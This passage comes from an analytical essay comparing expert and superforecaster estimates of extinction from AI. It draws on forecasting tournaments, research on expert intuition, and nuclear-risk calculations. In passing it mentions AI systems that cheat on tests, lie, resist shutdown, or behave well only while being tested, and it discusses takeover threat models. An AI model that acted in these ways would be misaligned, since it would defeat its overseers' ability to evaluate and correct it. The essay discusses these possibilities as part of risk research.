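The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for all three of the more technical premises, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. Including the premise about a trillion dollars of damage lowers these figures to about 10% and 14%. The estimates then diverge sharply, to 0.5% and 5.4%, because the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that such a failure would lead to permanent disempowerment, while Carlsmith gave 40%. The final premise widens the gap further, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics,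 on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters.

This weakens the simplest version of the specialist argument, since these superforecasters reached a low total because they expected people to contain the damage, not because they doubted that AI would become powerful or hard to control. They disagree with Carlsmith mostly about conflict and institutions, subjects in which AI researchers have no special training. However, Carlsmith is only one philosopher, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI engineers.

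The individual percentages also look fragile. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered alone. The May 2023 figures in the table came from a larger group of superforecasters after group discussion. The product of the median answers to the six premises fell from about 0.9% in the first round to 0.2% in the second, but the median of the forecasters' own overall estimates rose from 0.3% to 1%. The forecasters therefore weren't calculating their overall estimates from their answers to the premises.

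The direction of the mismatch in the second round fits an objection to Carlsmith's method. Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that splitting the risk this way may bias readers toward low estimates, because it lists the conditions for catastrophe instead of the conditions for humanity to reach lasting safety. Multiplying six moderate-looking probabilities gives a small product, but survival may also require many things to go right. The same warning applies to the four steps above, which are more useful for identifying who knows what than for producing a number.

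Carlsmith also released the individual answers from the first round, which allow a more direct test of whether knowing about AI raises a good forecaster's estimate. Good Judgment labeled ten of the 21 superforecasters as AI experts too. Their median estimate for existential catastrophe was about 0.15%, and the median for the other eleven was between 0.2% and 0.4% (it is a range because a few gave answers such as "less than 1%"). The groups are tiny, estimates within each ran from almost zero to above 10%, and it isn't clear how much expertise the label required. But if technical knowledge by itself made the danger obvious, the AI experts should have given at least somewhat higher estimates than the others.

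Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the results. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. He also admits that the main difficulty may be weighing the considerations, which is hard to argue about and may be what successful forecasters do best. If so, a superforecaster's estimate could be good even when the written explanation for it is poor.

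### If transformative AI arrives by 2070

The survey after the XPT offers another way to locate the gap. Assuming AGI by 2070 still left a sixfold gap, so the groups must disagree about more than whether powerful AI will arrive. FRI also asked about "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above the highest level of any earlier year. These are the medians for people who took the survey:

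| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples under either assumption, and given transformative AI the gap narrows to a factor of three.

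A rough calculation separates the two sources of disagreement. Suppose that AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI exists by 2070. Then

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction given AGI),

and dividing the first row by the second gives the chance of AGI that each group's answers imply, about 23% for superforecasters and 33% for AI experts. The experts' figure is about one and a half times as high. So disagreement about AGI's arrival explains a factor of about one and a half in the original ninefold gap, and the other factor of six comes from what happens afterward. The same calculation for transformative AI gives 23% and 67%, which splits the gap into two factors of about three. AI experts have a better claim to be heard on the first factor than on the second, and the answers don't settle which one is larger.

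The quadrupling may come partly from a change in the question. The first row is about extinction caused by AI. Hadshar reports that, for the conditional questions, FRI asked for the probability of "human extinction" and gave no further details, so people could have included nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, with no assumption about AI. The superforecasters may have answered a broader question while barely changing their minds when asked to assume AGI. More likely, the broader question and the AGI assumption both raised their estimates, but the survey can't separate the two effects.

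*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk to look for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The size of the gap means little because FRI had picked people for their disagreement. The questions each group focused on are more informative. Those most likely to change the concerned group's minds were about alignment, or whether developers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. The skeptics were more interested in whether AI would acquire lethal technologies and whether systems would show that they really do seek power. The two groups seem to have been focusing on different steps toward catastrophe.

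Even people who expect an AI takeover disagree about whether everyone would die. For this project, FRI counted only extinction or a million-year collapse to a tiny population or economy. One commenter thought this definition would cover only about a quarter of the catastrophic takeovers they expected, because they saw little reason for the population or economy to fall so far. A specialist who is right to fear losing control of AI could therefore be wrong about extinction.

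### Which experts?

The specialist argument also depends on whom we count as a specialist. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience or publications, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) replied. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Field's percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111, so probably only about eight were safety researchers.

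Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field didn't ask for a probability of extinction. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement with the second statement was 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry.

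Many of these experts hadn't studied the arguments for extinction. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown, and it is central to most arguments that AI will seek power. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Safety researchers knew more about such ideas and slightly less about machine learning.

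People who knew the safety ideas were more concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

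Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which would also produce a correlation between knowing the research and worrying. Field also had participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention extinction, and then answer again. Their opinions barely changed. One excerpt is limited exposure, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance is the main reason skeptics don't worry.

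Both groups that could count as specialists have a weakness. The people who build AI are a large and technically strong group, but many of them haven't thought closely about how AI might come to have dangerous goals. The people who study AI risk know the arguments, but most of them are in the field because they found those arguments convincing. Polling only people who chose to investigate UFOs would be a poor way to judge the chance of alien visits, although they know the most about the reported sightings. AI safety research has a much firmer technical basis, but the selection problem is similar.

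People who have studied the risk closely don't agree either. Twelve earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report, including AI safety researchers and philosophers, gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, even though they had all read the same long argument and several had spent years on the subject.

The XPT experts' figures may also reflect other people's estimates as well as their own understanding of AI. A commenter noted that the reading material for participants listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts hadn't wanted to stray far from them. One participant recalled, without being certain, that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's model and put in their own numbers. The superforecasters had the same reading material and gave much lower estimates, so the list can't have determined everyone's answer. But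 the more the experts relied on the list, the less their median reflects what specialists know.

### A broader panel in 2026

A newer and larger group of experts gives lower long-range figures than the XPT's AI experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected repeated forecasts about AI since 2025. In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 (FRI, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

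The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the XPT did, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It also gives the experts' estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and for one where AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
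| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, given slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, given rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts' forecast for 2030 roughly matches that of the XPT's AI experts, but it covers only about half as much time, so it implies a somewhat higher risk per year. Their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those of the XPT's AI experts and, in proportional terms, fall almost exactly midway between those of the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters.

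The difference probably has a lot to do with who is on the panel. Of the 277 experts in an earlier wave, 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry, but 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). More than half came from outside technical AI work. Economists and policy researchers may know more than engineers about how institutions would respond to a dangerous AI, so this isn't obviously a flaw. But the experts of 2022 and of 2026 are different kinds of people, so we can't read the lower figures as experts becoming less worried. The figures don't reflect a low opinion of AI's importance either. Among experts who answered both the first and eighth waves, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters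 Update Their AI Timelines*.

When LEAP experts assume rapid progress, their estimates of 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 almost match those of the XPT's AI experts. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two sets of experts could therefore be about how capable AI will become, a question on which technical specialists' views deserve the most weight. Superforecasters may be a different case. They were quite willing to predict that AI would do serious harm, both when assessing Carlsmith's premises and when FRI asked the LEAP panel about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave that disaster a 70% chance, and the median expert gave it 62%.

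## Does novelty weaken expert intuition just as much?

A builder learns to estimate how long a kitchen will take by finishing many kitchens and finding out which ones ran late. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction. If the lack of close precedents deprives generalists of base rates, it may also deprive specialists of trained judgment, because both depend on the same missing cases. This is the main reply to the argument for specialists, and it draws on decades of research into when experts' intuitions are reliable.

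### When a hunch deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition when they worked on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied firefighters and admired them. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, including his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

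Kahneman and Klein start from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This requires two conditions. First, there must be stable links between things a person can notice and what happens next, as in what they call a high-validity environment. Second, the person must have a real chance to learn those links through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

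Firefighting meets both conditions. A building usually shows some sign before it collapses, and a commander with ten years' experience has seen many such signs and soon learned what followed. Klein found that these commanders rarely compared options. They thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and then used it, adjusted it or moved on to the next. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could also spot dangerous infections before the blood tests came back. At first they couldn't say how, and some of the cues they used had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

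Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Stock pickers therefore get plenty of feedback but can learn little from it. Kahneman and Klein say the same of long-term political forecasting, citing Tetlock's finding that seasoned experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. That finding is a warning for generalists as well.

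People can develop good intuition despite uncertainty, as good poker players do when they learn which bets pay over time. Intuition becomes unreliable when experience teaches nothing about the question, and this can happen suddenly even to a real expert. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, so the building didn't behave as others had, even though the fire looked familiar. Expertise can also vary between tasks in the same job. Weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail, and auditors may do much better with unpaid bills than with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise report that superior performance in one field transfers very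 little to others.

People can't easily tell when they have crossed such a line, because a mistaken hunch feels much like a sound one. An AI expert's confidence that extinction is likely, or that the idea is absurd, is therefore weak evidence that the expert is right.

### Ten features of the task

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on expertise in different professions. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. He then looked for features of the work that separated good performance from poor performance.

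Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, arranged these features in a table of ten rows and applied it to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They thought that only one row clearly favored the forecasters, which was that people expect and allow some errors. Extinction is a different question from arrival dates. Here is how it fares on the same ten rows, and what has changed since 2012:

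| Experts tend to do well when | Forecasting extinction from AI | Change from 2012 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | It doesn't | Worse, since AI systems now change within months |
| They judge things, not behavior | They judge the behavior of AI systems and of people | None |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They don't | They can examine the same systems but dispute what the results mean |
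| The problem is fairly predictable | Not in the later steps toward extinction | Better for AI capabilities |
| People expect some errors | The most serious error leaves nobody to correct it | None |
| The task repeats | It doesn't | Smaller tasks now repeat, such as predicting the next model |
| They get feedback | None on extinction | Much more on how AI systems behave |
| They can analyze it objectively | Only in part | Better, through experiments |
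| They can split the problem up | They can | Some of the parts are now testable |
| Decision aids are common | They are rare | Slightly better |

Feedback has changed the most since 2012, when an AI with human-level abilities was a hypothetical machine about which, as Armstrong and Sotala put it, people had "but the haziest impression." Researchers can now give a real system a task, see whether it cheats, lies or resists being switched off, change its training, and try again. Someone who does this every week is in a position something like the nurse's, and may well develop good hunches about what the next system will do.

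Those hunches may not extend to extinction, though. Kahneman and Klein point out that a financial analyst can be good at judging how well a company will do but not whether its shares are underpriced. They also warn that frequent feedback on short-term judgments makes professionals overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback comes late and is hard to interpret. Years of testing AI systems could therefore make an expert much more confident about extinction but not much more accurate.

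Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, but didn't wash between patients, and so infected them and made the predictions come true. AI testing could instead give false reassurance. If a system recognized tests and behaved well only during them, researchers would see repeated good results and learn nothing about how it behaves elsewhere.

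Errors about extinction seem harder to learn from than errors about arrival dates. A forecaster who expected human-level AI by 2010 can admit the mistake and try again, and colleagues can learn from it. If people wrongly dismiss the risk of extinction and it happens, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Overestimating the risk is also hard to detect, because humanity's survival to 2100 would be compatible with both a 3% risk and a 0.38% risk.

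Experts also disagree widely with one another, as the forecasts of the XPT's AI experts showed. Armstrong and Sotala argue that when experts with the same background reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from their skill and experience, and others should discount them. That goes a little too far, since one camp may have noticed something real, but outsiders have no good way to tell which. Experts also interpret the same evidence differently. When a system cheats on a test, one researcher may see an early sign of dangerous goals and another an ordinary bug.

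Splitting the problem into claims that can be judged separately ought to help, and people have done this many times. Researchers can now partly check the claims that AI will become very capable and that training can give it goals nobody intended, but not whether such an AI could overpower governments or whether it would leave almost nobody alive. Splitting also hasn't yet made forecasters consistent, as the superforecasters' mismatched answers on Carlsmith's premises showed.

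So the reply to the specialists is right about extinction itself, since AI experts have had no practice predicting it and superforecasters have no data for a base rate. But novelty weakens experts' judgment less when they assess AI systems themselves, because they have far more experience with those systems than they did in 2012.

### A misread spreadsheet column

Armstrong and Sotala also had data that seemed to settle the question. Of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which the pair reduced to a single year each. They then compared the 62 predictions they took to be by experts with the 33 they took to be by non-experts. Twenty-one of the supposed experts' predictions (34%) and 13 of the others (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical, and both resembled a graph of 15 older predictions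 that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody counts as an "AI expert" on arrival dates.

This result was wrong. Had it been right, it would have been striking for the argument about novelty, because it would have meant that knowledge of AI made no visible difference even to forecasts about AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the data had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at their prediction, with eight possible entries such as "causal model," "outside view" and "expert authority." Exactly 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority," and 33 were not.

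That label appears to mean that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment, whether the expert or somebody else made the prediction. An AI researcher who gave reasons would not have received it, and a journalist who quoted an AI researcher could have. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and three others each appeared both with and without the label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake, and Sotala suggested that the misread column must have caused it.

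Grace didn't have time to classify all the predictors properly, but published some replacement figures from Armstrong, which divide them into four groups:

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse," and they don't show that experts were more accurate, because most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it, so the first row may partly reflect who joins the field. The data no longer seem to show that experts and non-experts think alike, but they don't establish the opposite either.

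Other parts of the paper don't depend on the column. The argument from task features doesn't rely on the spreadsheet, and it still gives good reason to expect poor forecasts where feedback is missing. The predictions were also widely scattered, with gaps of fifty years common, however one labels the people who made them. The resemblance to failed predictions holds only in a weak form. It applies to the predictions as a whole, and a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the failed predictions were bound to include few that forecast a long wait.

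The older claim is still easy to find. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), published two years before the correction, describes expert judgment about AI dates as generally poor. That may well be right, but anyone who cites the paper for this claim should rely on the task features and the paper's case studies, not the comparison with non-experts.

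### When experts calculate instead

The best reply is that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and experts don't always rely on it. An engineer can predict that a bridge of a new design will hold a truck before any truck has crossed it, by applying a theory of loads and materials that people have tested on thousands of other structures. If AI experts have a theory like that, their lack of practice with extinction matters much less.

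Theory did handle an unprecedented event in the case of nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. In that scenario, the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Physicists had no base rate for such an event and no experience of atomic explosions.

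The physicists could do a calculation, however. Fusion heats the air, but very hot air also loses energy, mainly because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around them. The reaction can spread only if

energy gained from fusion per second > energy lost to radiation per second.

Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote up an answer in 1946, a year after the first test, though their reasoning before the test may not have been exactly the same. They understood well how heated air would lose energy, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and throughout they chose a high figure for the energy released. The air still lost more energy than it gained at every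 temperature. The margin became uncomfortably thin at extreme temperatures, but heating enough air that far would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters, and even then another effect would have drained the energy away.

They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the atmosphere to burn. They also admitted that their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility. In 1979, physicists at another American weapons laboratory went further and ruled out a spreading reaction in the air or the sea under any real conditions. They found that igniting the oceans would require the water to contain twenty times more deuterium (heavy hydrogen) than it has, as well as a bomb of 20 million megatons.

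This is a strong example of specialist knowledge remaining useful in a novel situation. The physicists had never seen the event, but they had a good theory of its parts. A generalist with an excellent record of forecasting elections could have added very little.

### Castle Bravo

The same laboratory got another calculation badly wrong eight years later. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb produced 15. Other accounts give slightly different predictions, such as 5 to 6 megatons in Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but agree on the result.

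The mistake concerned the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected only the lithium-6, which made up 40%, to contribute much to the explosion, but the rest, lithium-7, also reacted. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, and a man on a Japanese fishing boat died. About 665 islanders received too much radiation, according to *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history of the test for the US Defense Department.

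These designers were among the best nuclear physicists in the world, and they knew that lives depended on their answer. Their theory of nuclear reactions was sound, but they left out an important reaction.

Bravo's designers needed an accurate figure, so anything they left out made their estimate less accurate. The physicists studying atmospheric ignition needed only to show that a deliberately exaggerated figure still fell short of what ignition required, which left some room for mistakes. But exaggerating known reactions gives limited protection against one that nobody has thought of. An omission as large as Bravo's might have mattered in the ignition calculation too, at least at the temperatures where the margin was thinnest.

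### The chance that the argument is wrong

A low estimate of a catastrophe is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. An expert who calculates a risk has really calculated P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The chance that a reader wants is

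P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose experts report a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster. Their argument looks excellent, and a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of the disaster at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

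One in a thousand isn't a pessimistic figure for serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and most flaws never lead to a retraction. They divide the ways of going wrong into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model may apply a good theory badly, or somebody may slip up in the calculation. Writing *T*, *M* and *C* for each of these being in order, and treating slips in the calculation as independent of the rest, they get

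P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M* | *T*) × P(*C*).

The paper gives Castle Bravo as an example of a bad model. Its example of a bad theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he based on its rate of cooling before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it from inside. For bad calculations, it cites audits that found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets in real use. The misread column in the AI data would be another calculation error.

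Even a careful safety argument can contain a flaw that goes unnoticed for years. Before physicists started up a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, some people worried that it might turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers pointed out that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth having survived so far, the same selection effect that weakens the record of safe inventions. Their corrected estimate was even lower.

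Doubt of this kind affects low estimates much more than high ones. Suppose each group in the XPT allowed a 10% chance that its own reasoning was flawed, and in that case adopted the other group's median for extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.38% to 0.64%, an increase of more than two thirds, while the AI experts' would fall only from 3% to 2.7%. The effect is stronger for 2030, where the median superforecaster gave one in a million and the median AI expert one in 5,000. To stay at one in a million with one in 5,000 as the fallback, a superforecaster would have to be at least 99.5% sure of their own argument, which is a lot of confidence in a prediction about an unprecedented technology.

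But this doesn't mean everyone should raise their estimates. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post on the same idea, explains that finding a flaw in an argument sends people back to what they would have believed without it. If an election model makes one candidate a near certainty, doubts about the model should move a person back toward even odds. Someone who gives a lottery ticket a one-in-a-billion chance needn't raise it much, because they never had a reason to expect anything higher. The two groups disagree about whether AI extinction is more like the election or the lottery, and the candidate base rates are too far apart to settle it.

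### Does AI risk have a theory this good?

AI risk has nothing comparable to the theory behind the ignition calculation. That calculation compared quantities that physicists could measure or safely exaggerate, using well-tested laws to connect them. For AI extinction, nobody knows which quantities to compare. One could try to compare how fast an AI gains power with how fast people can take that power away, but neither has agreed units, and there is no law for predicting what happens when the first exceeds the second.

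The closest things to a theory cover only parts of the problem. Scaling laws are well-tested regularities, but they predict how well a system will perform, not what it will do with its abilities. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people can forecast reasonably well, from progress that needs a new idea, which they can't. To the extent that more computing power keeps producing better AI, specialists can base their forecasts of capabilities on something better than intuition.

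Instrumental convergence is more directly about the danger itself. It is a reason to expect AI systems to seek power, and researchers can now look for that behavior in real systems. But it doesn't let us predict how strong the tendency will be in systems trained in a particular way, or how often it will persist despite attempts to correct it, so it is closer to Teller's original worry than to the calculation used to answer it.

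In an argument like Carlsmith's, the multiplication is easy to check, and nearly all the doubts are about what Ord and colleagues call the theory and the model. The same is true of reassuring arguments, such as the claim that people would notice a dangerous AI and stop it in time. That claim is also a causal story without measured quantities, and its defenders can't show, as the physicists did, that even an exaggerated danger would fall short of some limit. With so much doubt on both sides, the second half of the formula dominates, so the answer depends mostly on what a person would believe if their argument failed.

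Perhaps this standard is too high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA against the 1986 launch that killed seven people. It notes that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and argues that their evidence differed from the evidence about AI only in degree. Decisions about risk often have to rely on experts' rough, disputed judgments, since doing nothing is also a choice. That seems right as practical advice, but the difference in degree is large, because the engineers knew which part they were worried about and had seen damage to it on earlier flights. The comparison is also a better reason to listen to a warning than to accept a specialist's estimate over a generalist's.

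A theory of AI risk could still become more credible. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether an estimate for a huge disaster also gives the right frequency for smaller, more common ones. Astronomers can do this with asteroids, but Freitas-Groff tried it with AI incidents, without a causal theory, and the attempt failed. If a theory correctly predicted how often AI systems would escape people's control in small ways, and under what kinds of training, it would justify trusting AI experts on the later steps in a way that their intuition can't.

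## Does forecasting skill carry over to events unlike any before?

When no theory of a danger is good enough to calculate with, a forecaster has to decide how far to trust each of several rough ones. The case for generalists is that they do this well. They tend to consider more than one explanation, look for reasons they might be wrong, and revise their estimates as news comes in, none of which requires knowing how to train an AI system. Specialists know more, but many have spent years working with one theory of their subject, among colleagues who accept it too. That does little harm when the theory is well tested, as it was for the physicists who asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but otherwise a specialist may be defending a theory that nobody has checked.

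On this argument, novelty helps generalists because much of what specialists know becomes less useful, while specialists stay just as attached to it. There is good evidence that commitment to a single theory hurts forecasts, but it is much less clear that good forecasters' habits keep working on unfamiliar subjects.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For a typical question, each person divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping it or gaining it at the next election.

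Specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to beat scholars with doctorates in other subjects, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes." Undergraduates did far worse than either group. The popular claim that experts do no better than newspaper readers or chance is therefore too harsh. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Still, the experts had trouble beating a simple extension of past base rates on questions such as changes of leader.

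People's style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than what they had studied. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their theory. This is a reason to worry about an AI researcher's forecast for 2100 if it rests on a single argument about power-seeking.

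But the labels don't match the two groups in the XPT. A superforecaster who dismisses AI risk because technology enthusiasts always exaggerate is relying on one big idea, and Peter McCluskey's account of the tournament suggests that several did something like this. An AI expert who weighs five accounts of how things might go wrong is a fox. So the book supports trusting foxes, but readers would have to look at how each forecaster reasons to find them.

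### What the Good Judgment Project added

In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a forecasting tournament. Tetlock helped lead one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Each year the project labeled its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. They became more accurate the following year, whereas their scores should have fallen back toward the average if they had merely been lucky.

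According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent more time thinking and updating. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. A statistical model with all these factors has a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation between forecasters. Since political knowledge is one of the factors, even the generalists' success on political questions came partly from knowing about politics.

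Finding good forecasters improved the project's results more than anything it did to train them, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. This complicates the case for generalists, because the project chose forecasters for their accuracy on hundreds of questions with known answers. Nobody can select people for accuracy on extinction in the same way.

The method of combining forecasts probably explains much of the project's best-known result, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found that this description of the result is wrong, because the winner was the project's best statistical method for combining forecasts. It pooled ordinary volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result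 closer to 0 or 1. Its error score was 0.15, compared with 0.23 for a market in which analysts traded predictions with one another. When the volunteers traded in their own market, they did only about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of their forecasts did notably worse.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The analysts also may not have been experts on the questions they forecast. One commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist in Horn of Africa politics could have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

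Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers also thought, with 40% confidence, that expertise might help more in complex fields such as machine learning, and suggested looking for machine learning professionals who enjoy forecasting. The evidence as of 2022 gave little reason to expect a large advantage for either group, and almost all of it came from questions far more ordinary than extinction.

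### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

In 2022, Tetlock could also score some much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, he had asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions.

Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

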